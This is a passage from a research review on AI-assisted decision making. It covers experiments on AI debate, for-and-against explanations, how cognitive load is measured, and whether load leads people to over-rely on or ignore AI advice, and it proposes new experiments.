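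Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans, mostly students from a university debating team, and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% with a single adviser, which is no real difference. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments. Judges rated how well debaters answered each other at 1.6 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people. GPT-4 also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and when it was the only adviser, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer than if it argued for the right one.

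Stronger debaters changed the result. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, also an old model now, and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. When language models were the judges, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

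This bears on whether two-sided formats will get worse as models improve. Skill at arguing seems to help the truthful side more when an opponent can expose false claims, at least on questions that a quotation can settle. Quotations marked as genuine may account for some of the benefit, because judges could trust them whichever side presented them. Si and colleagues' readers had no such marks.

The comparison with a single adviser favours debate, however, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than a system that gives its best answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, a language model that could read the story answered 92.5% of questions correctly, though the set of questions was partly different. A person who simply accepted its answers would probably have beaten the 88% that judges achieved after debates. Debate is most useful when nobody knows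 whether the AI is honest or competent. When the adviser has a good record, debate has the same problem as other two-sided formats.

Kenton and colleagues' results, as Recchia and colleagues describe them, show that problem clearly. Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose which answer to defend and used weaker language models as judges. Adding an opponent did not consistently help the judges overall. They did better when the AI had chosen the wrong answer and worse when it had chosen the right one, the same trade-off that Si and colleagues found with human readers.

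Two other results make it harder to tell how much the replies contribute. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Parrish and colleagues in which two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, so a single exchange may be too short. They also describe an experiment in which Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with several simpler formats. The strongest of these was a pair of arguments, one for each answer, with no replies. Hearing both sides may therefore account for part of the benefit researchers credit to debate.

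Judges also have to follow the exchange. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of their mistakes. In 25%, they ended the debate after one round, before anyone could reply to a false claim. A for-and-against explanation offers roughly one round.

The story questions were also unusual because judges had no prior opinion about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, on which many people do have opinions. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Every type of judge in the study, including language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds, did better with debate than with a single adviser. Debate's advantage therefore extends beyond fiction, although these judges were much less accurate than those who had read debates about stories.

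### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing experiments don't show whether people resist wrong advice because they read the counter-arguments or because they cannot see what the machine recommends. They also don't show how the answer changes when the machine is nearly always right, though one experiment could address both questions.

An experiment to test this would give each of three groups a different version of a current model's evidence: reasons for its answer only, reasons for and against every option, or those same reasons followed by a round of replies. Half of each group would also see the model's recommendation. The three texts should be equally long, because people tend to treat length as a sign of quality. The task should have at least three possible answers and real consequences for the participants. Ideally, the participants would be professionals judging the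 kind of case they normally handle.

Different groups would use the model on sets of cases where it was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. Its errors should be genuine, since a wrong answer that researchers have told a model to defend may be easier to spot. Another group would work without AI, to show how often people choose the model's wrong answer without having seen it. Researchers need this figure to interpret agreement with a hidden recommendation. Asking every participant for a first answer would be cheaper but would itself reduce overreliance.

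The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50% takes roughly 390 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If each person sees 40 cases and the model gets 95% of them right, each person sees only two pieces of wrong advice, so each group needs about 195 people. People see more wrong advice when the model is less accurate, so each group needs about 49 people at 80% accuracy and about 25 at 60%. With six groups at each level of accuracy, the experiment needs about 1,600 people, and more once the analysis allows for one person's answers tending to resemble each other. Nearly three quarters of the 1,600 would be in the groups with the most accurate model, which probably explains why researchers have preferred advisers that are wrong a quarter or half of the time.

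Miller's position would gain strong support if people who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers even with the recommendation on screen, and rejected no more right answers when the model was 95% accurate. If overreliance fell only when the recommendation was hidden, designers could reduce it without writing counter-arguments. The case for showing both sides would then depend on how many right answers the arguments helped people recover.

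## Whether for-and-against explanations raise measured cognitive load

Miller and his critics both expect for-and-against explanations to take more mental effort than a recommendation. Kornowicz ran the most direct test and did not find this. People who had the evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per decision than people without it, but they reported about the same cognitive load. Either the evidence was easy to use or many people did not read it, and we cannot tell which from the usual measure of load.

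### What the measures can miss

Most researchers measure load with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own success, effort and frustration. The question about mental demand, as reproduced in *Connecting the Dots* (2026), is "How mentally demanding was the task?" The original procedure also weights the six ratings by how much each one mattered to the person, but *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that researchers often skip this step.

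An unweighted average of six ratings can hide a change in mental demand, the rating that matters most here. If an explanation raises mental demand by 12 points out of 100 and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 2. Physical demand is almost irrelevant to someone reading a screen. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a more complex chatbot conversation increased cognitive load but made no significant difference to physical demand. The success rating can even lower the average while mental demand rises, because people who think they did well get a lower load score. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer could therefore reduce reported load.

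Decision time can be measured without relying on users' memory or self-assessment. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinical users judged an AI's findings on chest X-rays. They took 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a highlighted image, 42.8 with an explanation in words and 43.1 with both. Whether the explanation was correct did not significantly affect the time. However, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that heatmaps made factory workers and radiologists more accurate without slowing them down, perhaps because a heatmap takes little time to read.

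Response time can reflect cognitive load that accuracy does not. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), more complex explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy. But time is only a rough measure of load, because a person can read a long, simple text without strain, and someone who answers quickly may have understood the explanation at once or skipped it.

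Researchers can also give participants a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If participants respond more slowly while reading an explanation, the explanation is probably taking up mental capacity they would otherwise use to respond to the tone. This measures load as it happens, but the second task adds load of its own and may make participants skim text they would normally read.

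EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, also tracks load from moment to moment, but it may not agree with a questionnaire. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) compared the two measures in four people using a system that helps them write requests to an AI. All four reported less load with the system, but those whose EEG readings fell the most tended to report the smallest improvements. Four people are too few to show that the measures conflict. The measures could also both be accurate, since a task may have a few demanding moments and still seem easy afterwards.

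Another approach is to calculate load from the explanation itself. *Engaging with AI* (2025) gives visual explanations an "Explanation Information Load" of 1.749 and displays of the AI's confidence one of 0.602. Scores like these measure how much there is to read, whether or not people read it.

### Kornowicz's income experiment

Kornowicz ran his experiment on above-median incomes in October 2024, with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four real people, including age, education, working hours, height and whether the person smoked. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 15 of the 20 people used in the experiment. Participants who had its help read in the instructions that it was 77% accurate.

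The evidence came from SHAP, a method that takes the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the person's characteristics. A positive share counts as evidence for an above-median income and a negative share as evidence against it. The two lists together contained up to 20 reasons, about as many as the 18 in the house example. People in a pretest did not understand bar charts like those Le and colleagues used, so Kornowicz added a written version by GPT-4o.

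Each participant worked in one of five conditions. In the one Kornowicz calls "Evaluative AI", participants saw no recommendation and pressed one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against.

| Condition | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 | 0.275 |
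| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 | 0.270 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 | 0.280 |

Kornowicz predicted that the Evaluative AI group would make the best decisions, take the longest and report the highest load, but none of these predictions held. The groups did not differ significantly in Brier score or NASA-TLX. They did differ significantly in time, and all three evidence groups were slower than both of the other groups. Le and colleagues, by contrast, had found that evidence on every option did not lengthen decisions.

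The accuracy results are less reassuring for evaluative AI than "no significant difference" suggests. The Evaluative AI group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Based on the published averages and spreads, its gap from the recommendation-only group is about three standard errors, which would normally count as a clear difference. Kornowicz used a rank-based test, which gives less weight to extreme scores, and corrected for testing several hypotheses. A few very bad scores may therefore account for much of the gap. Each participant made only four estimates, so a single confident mistake, such as answering 90% for someone who earns less than the median, adds 0.20 to the participant's score.

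The load results don't rule out an effect either. The difference in NASA-TLX score between Evaluative AI and the recommendation alone was 0.005, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.04 (calculated from the same published figures). This rules out a large increase in the overall score. But if the score is a plain average of the six ratings and the other five stayed the same, mental demand could have risen by nearly a quarter of its scale undetected.

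### Whether people handed their thinking to the machine

After the four estimates, participants described in their own words how they had made their decisions. Those without AI named an average of 3.08 of the 20 characteristics, and those in the Evaluative AI group named an average of 1.59. Kornowicz suggests that people were offloading, or letting an external aid do some of their thinking, and that automation bias may have been involved.

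Most of this decline has little to do with for-and-against evidence. People who saw only the AI's recommended number named 2.01 characteristics, so the recommendation alone was associated with more than two thirds of the drop. Switching from a recommendation to Evaluative AI could account for at most the rest, about 0.4 of a characteristic.

The averages also include people who named no characteristics, and the main change with AI was that there were more of these people. Without AI, 92% of people named at least one characteristic, compared with 55% of the Evaluative AI group. Among those who named any, the average was about 3.3 without AI and 2.9 with Evaluative AI. The group given both a recommendation and evidence had the highest average, about 3.7.

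Some of those people may have stopped thinking about the characteristics. Others may have written "I compared the arguments for and against", which names no characteristic even if the writer considered a dozen. About half of the people in the evidence groups mentioned the AI in their descriptions, which the control group had no reason to do. People may also have named fewer characteristics because they used the AI's help efficiently. The model had learned which facts predict income, so a person who used its evidence to ignore meat consumption and concentrate on education would name fewer facts and might judge better.

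Kornowicz did not measure overreliance, so his experiment cannot show automation bias directly. The Brier scores are some evidence against it in the Evaluative AI group. The model scored 0.178, better than the 0.200 of people working alone, so people who adopted its judgement would have improved. The Evaluative AI group did worse than both. Its members may still have used the evidence carelessly, for example by following whichever list looked stronger, but they weren't reproducing the model's answer. The recommendation-only group scored 0.173, which is about what copying the model would produce, though its members could also have achieved this by sensibly combining the AI's judgement with their own.

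A direct test would compare people's estimates in the cases where the model was wrong. The model was wrong about a quarter of the people in the sample, so each participant would have seen about one such case. The two groups that saw a recommendation would have given around 160 judgements of wrong advice, enough for a rough estimate.

### Why the load scores barely moved

Kornowicz's explanation is that the extra time was too short to be tiring. The evidence added about a minute at most over four decisions. Participants also answered the questionnaire only once, after making all four estimates and describing in writing how they decided. By then, their memory of struggling with one list of reasons may have faded, and some may have included the effort of writing in their ratings.

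Each participant saw only one format. Rating how demanding a task was requires a standard of comparison, and participants who never saw the shorter version may have judged the longer one against similar tasks.

The most likely explanation, though, is that people skimmed the arguments. In one of the sample screens, the arguments run to roughly 200 words in English translation. At about 240 words a minute, an adult would need 50 seconds to read the text alone. People in the evidence-only group took 56 seconds to read the 20 facts, look at the charts and the arguments, and set their estimate. That was only 15 seconds longer than people with no arguments to read took. Many of them can't have read everything, and they may have looked at the charts and read a few sentences.

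Clicks in the Evaluative AI group recorded whether participants opened the evidence, but not whether they read it. Of the 91 participants, 57 opened both lists in every round, and the other 34 skipped at least one list at some point. Most people who opened both lists did so within a few seconds, too quickly to have read one before opening the other, though they could have read both afterwards.

People may instead have used the evidence and saved as much effort as they spent on it, because it showed which of the 20 facts mattered. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used one of three explanation formats for an optimisation task, and reported significantly less mental demand and effort with an explanation than in a baseline phase without one. The format made no significant difference. Practice could explain part of the improvement if the baseline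 phase came first, but the result at least shows that more reading need not make a task feel harder.

### Load and time in medical students

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found large differences in cognitive load between explanation formats. The analysis covered 246 prospective physicians, who looked at chest X-rays and decided whether each patient had COVID-19. Each participant worked once without an explanation and once with each of five kinds of explanation, and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7 immediately after each image.

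| Explanation | Median effort | Seconds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 72.6 | 49% |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 51.7 | 55% |
| What change would alter the output | 5 | 49.8 | 65% |
| Similar images | 4 | 60.1 | 68% |
| Why not the other answer | 3 | 38.9 | 81% |
| Why this answer | 2 | 34.5 | 87% |

None of these is a for-and-against explanation. The closest comparison is between the last two rows, since "why not" is contrastive and includes the answer that the AI rejected. People took slightly longer with "why not" than with "why", found it slightly more demanding, and were right less often. This weakly supports the view that a second option adds load.

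Higher effort went with longer times in Herm's study but not in Kornowicz's. Herm's study was much more likely to detect this relationship. Its fastest and slowest conditions were 38 seconds apart, compared with 16 in Kornowicz's. Its participants also saw every format and rated each one soon afterwards, so they could compare how easy they were.

Low effort in Herm's experiment may partly reflect people accepting the AI's answer. Participants who saw no explanation did no better than guessing, although the model was right about 96% of the images in its validation set, so they were probably not following its answer. A "why" explanation reveals the model's answer. If these explanations worked mainly by revealing it, people would answer quickly, accurately and with little effort without checking anything, and they would still answer quickly and with little effort when the model was wrong. Herm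 acknowledges that he did not measure reliance and that short times could indicate overreliance.

This also makes his summary measure hard to interpret. He combines accuracy, effort and time into one figure for "mental efficiency", on which "why" explanations score highest, at 0.34. With a model this accurate, people who accepted its advice without thinking would score very well. Some participants may have been careless, because accuracy generally rose as effort fell, but the answers rated "extremely low" in effort were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that this could be chance, or that people make mistakes when a task demands too little of them.

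### Loan decisions that felt easy and were wrong

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured reliance as well as load. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications and rated the difficulty of each from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

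One kind of explanation was a bar chart of the features that counted for and against the AI's prediction, in effect a small for-and-against explanation next to a recommendation. Cau and Spano do not report that it changed cognitive load. They report a change only for the counterfactual explanation, which showed three altered versions of the application that would have led the AI to a different decision. A counterfactual shows what would have to be different for the AI to give the opposite answer, but it gives no evidence that the opposite answer is right.

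With counterfactuals, the difference in rated difficulty between correct and incorrect AI advice shifted by about half a point, making correct advice feel relatively easier. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals reduce load when the AI is right, but they also found that people considered counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar charts. The difficulty ratings concerned the loan decision, while the understanding ratings concerned the explanation, so people may have found the explanation hard and the decision easy. That would favor formats that show more than one option, but this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

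Counterfactuals also seem to have helped people catch the AI's errors. The estimates imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right.

The ratings for individual loans show why low load is not a sign of good judgement. Across the formats with AI advice, the results were:

| AI's prediction | AI's confidence | Correct decisions | Difficulty |
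|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2 loans) | high | 85% and 90% | 3.3 and 3.1 |
| Wrong (2 loans) | high | 15% and 27% | 3.3 and 3.4 |
| Right (3 loans) | low | 44% to 71% | 3.7 to 3.8 |
| Wrong (1 loan) | low | 28% | 3.5 |

The AI's confidence affected cognitive load more reliably than its correctness did, reducing difficulty by about 0.4 points. When the AI was confident, people found the decision almost equally easy whether the AI was right or wrong. Most of them accepted its mistake on the loans it got wrong, and difficulty alone would not have revealed this.

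### Clinicians and breast ultrasound

Most participants in the studies above were not working professionals, but Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 clinicians who work with breast cancer, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in sets of ten. They first worked alone. They then received the AI's answer, then its probability for each of the three diagnoses as well, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally a version of the location that showed areas of high and low confidence. After each set, they rated mental demand and stress on scales from NASA-TLX.

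Mental demand did not change significantly as the displays became more detailed. It was 0.04 to 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale than with the AI's answer alone. Stress was higher in all three more detailed conditions, but the increase was significant only when the system first marked the tumour's location (0.39 points). The researchers tested six differences, so one of this size could easily have occurred by chance.

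All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached the detailed ones. If practice made the task easier while the extra information made it harder, the two effects could have cancelled out. Tiredness could explain some of the added stress. The displays also contained no arguments. Probabilities for three diagnoses show how strongly the AI favours each one, but a clinician can read them faster than three lists of reasons.

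Rezaeian and colleagues asked about mental demand and stress separately, and the ratings moved in opposite directions, which an average would have hidden. A clinician may find an extra display no harder to process but still feel more uneasy, for instance because it points to something they had not noticed.

### Telling an easy explanation from an unread one

People may report low cognitive load because an explanation is good and they understand it easily, or because they ignore it. More questions about effort will not distinguish these cases, because people would truthfully give the same answers in both. Researchers also need to know whether people read the evidence and whether it affected their decisions.

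Researchers can answer the first of these with eye-tracking, which records how long people look at each reason. Herm recommends using it alongside EEG. Without an eye-tracker, an interface could reveal one reason at a time and record how long it stays open, though this would make the format less like the one under test. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could vary the evidence. In Kornowicz's task, for example, all participants could see the same 20 facts and the same display, except that the strongest argument against a high income would be left out for half of them. If the two groups gave the same estimates, the argument did not affect their decisions.

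| What happened | Time spent looking at the reasons | Estimates when a strong reason is removed | Response to a tone | Reported load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read easily | enough to read them | change | hardly slower | low |
| Not read | very short | stay the same | hardly slower | low |
| Read with difficulty | long | change | much slower | high |
| Read, then given up on | long | stay the same | much slower | high |

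Asking people what they remember is easier but less informative. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making*, people who remembered more of a conversation also reported slightly more mental demand, with a correlation of 0.13. This fits the idea that some low ratings come from people who paid little attention, but the correlation is very weak. People can also remember an argument that played no part in their decision, as Petty and Cacioppo's unprepared student shows.

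Kornowicz's software recorded every click, so his data would allow a rough first check without a new experiment. If the 57 people who always opened both lists reported more load than the 34 who did not, low engagement would be part of the reason for the flat average. One weakness is that people chose whether to open the lists, and those who enjoy weighing arguments may open more of them and find them less tiring. Randomly assigning people to see the lists or not removes that problem, but some people shown the lists will not read them. A researcher would need both random assignment and eye-tracking to estimate how much load the evidence causes in people who read it.

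## Whether cognitive load makes people accept advice or ignore it

The warning that long explanations cause automation bias combines three claims: busy people check machines less, reading the explanation makes them too busy, and overloaded people accept the machine's advice rather than ignore it. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* does not separate these claims. It argues that an explanation must reduce cognitive load to reduce automation bias, because load makes clinicians less certain and therefore more biased. Yet each claim could be true without the others. A nurse who keeps getting phone calls may stop checking alerts that come with no explanation. A doctor faced with a page of arguments may close it and keep to the original diagnosis.

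Researchers need to measure both overreliance and underreliance to find out whether cognitive load makes people accept advice or ignore it. If load makes people accept more advice, both good and bad, overreliance rises and underreliance falls. The opposite happens if load makes them ignore advice. Load could also make people worse at telling good advice from bad, in which case both errors would rise.

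### Whether busy people check less

Most research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control, where one person often has several tasks at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A pilot who is steering by hand, for example, has less attention left for checking an automated system that monitors the engines. The load in this account comes from other work, so we can infer little from it about a person with one decision to make and a long explanation to read.

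Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, to see whether automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. They found that it does, mostly in diagnosis and where the machine's output is complicated to verify. They conclude that the bias seems to depend on cognitive load, and suggest reducing load to prevent it. However, they rated how complicated each task was to verify rather than measuring the participants' cognitive load. Complicated output also takes more effort to check, so people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit would show the same bias. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

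Hard decisions cause a similar problem. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe two of their group's studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but overrelied on it much more in difficult ones. Difficult decisions are more demanding, but Zhang and Reicherts think people follow the AI because they have no good answer of their own. In another of the group's studies, overreliance grew over time even when people worked in short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness cannot be the whole explanation.

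### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and Coiera also worked on the experiment with prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which varied cognitive load directly. The 120 medical students had to prescribe every medicine on each patient's list except the one that was unsafe. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts that might matter, such as allergies or test results. Complex scenarios had eight medicines and nine other facts. In a third version, the software interrupted a simple scenario, and students had to find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose before they could continue.

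| Scenario | Missed the unsafe medicine, no alerts | Missed it, faulty alerts | Obeyed a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts did a lot of harm in every row, but neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed how much. Missed errors were already so common that they could not have risen much. Obedience to false alarms could have risen more, but it was slightly lower in the harder conditions.

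A second analysis, summarised in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), compared the students' cognitive load. The students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, so the attempt to raise load had worked. But those who missed unsafe medicines had significantly lower load than those who caught them, the opposite of what we would expect if high load had caused the mistakes.

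The more natural explanation is that skipping the checks made the task easier. Students who opened the built-in drug reference spent 34% of their time on it when they had no alerts, 18% when the alerts were correct and 27% when they were faulty. Those who missed the unsafe medicine spent 24.7% of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who didn't. The complex scenarios did not produce more mistakes, although they should have if students had skipped checks because they felt overload coming, and so never experienced it.

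The complex scenarios give some support to the claim that busy people check less. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the drug reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Based on the median time for each kind of scenario, that is roughly 55 seconds for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. But in complex scenarios they were no less likely to open the relevant entry and no more likely to make the mistake. Even when students looked up a safe medicine that had set off a false alarm, 45.9% of them left it out.

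Qualified clinicians also made bad decisions when load was low. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they rated the work as less burdensome and were more confident, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Radiologists who stopped using the AI

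Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the AI's, which differed from theirs in most cases and came with no explanation.

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. The AI often marked areas that they had already judged normal. After years of this, they usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. One called the tool "just another step for me to do". In the children's department, an AI estimated bone age from x-rays and automatically entered it in the report. The radiologists there rarely changed their minds either.

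The chest radiologists were also overextended, but they investigated the AI's marks by zooming in, changing the contrast and looking at older scans, and they regularly revised their diagnoses. They believed that the tool sometimes found lung nodules they had missed, which made the extra time worthwhile. A heavy workload therefore can't by itself explain why the other two departments stopped using the AI. The difference fits better with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit. However, the chest radiologists also had more to check with, while radiologists assessing bone age had only one x-ray and a textbook of standard images.

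The burden in this hospital came from too little explanation. One breast radiologist could not see why the AI had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical. Reasons for and against each mark might have saved her some work, contrary to the claim that explanations cause the overload. However, Lebovitz and colleagues warn that explanations take time to understand, and that being able to use the AI's advice does not make people willing to use it.

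These radiologists ignored advice, but we can't tell whether they relied on it too little. Lebovitz and colleagues did not have full records of what happened to the patients, and many of the dismissed marks may have been false alarms.

Pilots whom Zhang and Reicherts' group interviewed similarly feared that an AI in the cockpit would become a burden when their workload was already high. They said they would not trust it blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation.

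### People who accept more advice when they get less of it

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, propose that cognitive burden makes people reject good advice. They asked online participants to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and analysed the answers of 455 people. Participants chose an option, read a recommendation and the reasoning behind it, and then kept or changed their choice. One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, for which everyone received advice.

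| Participants | Advice | Accepted advice | Burden (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | always | 38.2% | 2.64 |
| Self-rated experts (115) | sometimes withheld | 53.3% | 2.14 |
| Everyone else (340) | always | 73.4% | 2.81 |
| Everyone else (340) | sometimes withheld | 68.1% | 2.81 |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts about 15 percentage points more likely to accept the rest. Acceptance fell among everyone else, but that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that experts get tired of comparing the AI's view with their own. When experts had started with a wrong answer, those who always received advice accepted less of it as the session went on, while those who had a break from it did not. The researchers also cite a 2022 study by You and colleagues, in which people took less algorithmic advice when it was more of a burden to process.

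The evidence that burden explains the main result is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that reduced burden accounts for 2.3 of the 15 points. Their model finds almost no other effect of withholding advice, but this doesn't establish burden as the full explanation, because the model assumes that any other effect was the same for both groups. A 15-point rise among 115 people and a 5-point fall among 340 nearly cancel out, so the estimated average would probably be close to zero whatever the true role of burden.

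Participants also rated their burden after the last decision, so repeatedly disagreeing with the AI may have made the session more tiring for some experts. Because the AI never gave wrong advice, the experiment could not detect overreliance. It also varied how often people received advice, not how much explanation came with it, so it does not show what a longer explanation would do.

### Working to a deadline

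Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured responses to both right and wrong advice. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right half the time. Each person worked under three payment rules: a 50-cent bonus for a right answer, the same bonus with an 80-cent penalty for a wrong one, and a bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some also saw highlighted words, and some saw a short explanation by ChatGPT.

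Among people given either kind of explanation, both reliance measures got worse under the deadline. Those who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one less often, and those who began with a right answer gave it up more often when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith suggest that stress made participants rely more on the AI, and one participant described doing so. But greater reliance alone would have made people switch to the AI's right answers more often, so the averages look more like people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad.

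Even that conclusion is tentative. In the statistical models, pressure predicted overall accuracy but did not predict either measure of reliance. People also took only about 20 seconds per review under the deadline, so they were rushing more than they needed to. A deadline may affect people by making them anxious rather than by filling their working memory.

ChatGPT's explanations improved both measures when there was no added pressure, but not under either the penalty or the deadline. Perhaps people benefit from an explanation only when they are calm enough to use it. These explanations were one-sided and about a sentence long, and a for-and-against explanation would take a hurried reader more effort.

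### What might decide between acceptance and neglect

Overloaded people may do whatever takes the least effort, which could reconcile these findings, though none of the studies tested this. Whether they follow the machine or ignore it would then depend on which the interface makes easier.

| Situation | Easiest thing to do | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing software misses an error | carry on | missed the error |
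| Prescribing software raises a false alarm | remove the medicine, since overriding requires a reason | removed it |
| AI marks a normal area on a breast scan | keep one's own judgement | dismissed the mark |
| AI disagrees with a financial choice | leave the first choice, which is already filled in | self-rated experts often left it |

Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on "alert fatigue", in which clinicians who receive a great many alerts accept fewer of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Users keep getting requests to let the agent continue, and they stop paying attention to what they approve. In both cases people face more requests than they want to think about, and they can get on with the job by dismissing the alert or approving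 the request.

Ease doesn't explain every case, though. The radiologists estimating bone age could easily have accepted the AI's estimate, which was already in the report, but they usually kept their own. They considered the task straightforward and had already formed a judgement. The AI's disagreement made some of them doubt themselves, but looking again at the same x-ray and textbook rarely gave them a reason to change their answer. People judging hotel reviews had also answered first, but they had little to base their answer on, since people get only about 55% right on that task without help. An overloaded person may therefore keep an existing answer if they have good grounds for it and take the machine's if they were mostly guessing. The chest radiologists show that people may also make the effort when they believe the tool finds things they miss.

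If this is right, the same for-and-against explanation could have opposite effects on different people. Suppose it gives 18 reasons about the price of a house, with a recommendation at the top. A first-time buyer who is short of time would probably accept the recommendation, while an estate agent would price the house from experience and ignore the display. An average over both might show no effect of load.

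### An experiment that varies both sources of load

In cognitive load theory, the demands on working memory add up, so a long explanation might do harm only when people are also doing a second task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 10 units of working memory and that pricing a house takes 4. A short explanation takes 2 more, a long one takes 5, and a second task takes 3. The total exceeds 10 only when the person has both the long explanation and the second task, which bring it to 12.

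| | No second task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 6 | 9 |
| Long explanation | 9 | 12 |

Only people with both a long explanation and a second task exceed the limit. Testing long explanations without a second task would therefore show no overload, and neither would testing short explanations with one. The experiments on prescribing, financial advice and hotel reviews don't rule out overload from the combination, because none varied the length of the explanation. Kornowicz inferred possible automation bias from people who had evidence to read but no competing task.

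The missing experiment would randomly assign participants to the four cells of this table. The long explanation could give all 18 reasons about a house, and the short one the six strongest, chosen to keep the same balance between the prices. For the second task, some participants could memorise seven digits before each house and repeat them afterwards, and the others could do the same with one digit, so that everyone followed the same routine. The researchers would have to pay for correct digits as well as correct prices, or participants could avoid the load by ignoring the digits.

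All four groups would see a recommendation, and the researchers would record both overreliance and underreliance. Each group should include professionals and first-time buyers, analysed separately in case load has opposite effects on them. Repeating the experiment without the recommendation would show whether load still makes people more likely to choose the AI's answer when they can't see it.

To test whether a second task changes the effect of length, the researchers have to compare two differences, which takes about 780 cases of wrong advice per group, twice as many as measuring one difference. If each person judges 40 houses and the AI is right 80% of the time, each person sees eight cases of wrong advice, so the four groups need about 390 people in all. Analysing professionals and buyers separately doubles that number, and repeating the experiment without a recommendation doubles it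 again, bringing the total to at least 1,560.

If the long explanation increased overreliance only among people who were memorising seven digits, designers could show busy users a shorter one and keep the long one for when they are less busy. If memorising the digits did as much harm with a short explanation as with a long one, cutting the reasons from 18 to six would not help, and an employer would do better to reduce interruptions.

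## Lighter explanation formats and what they lose

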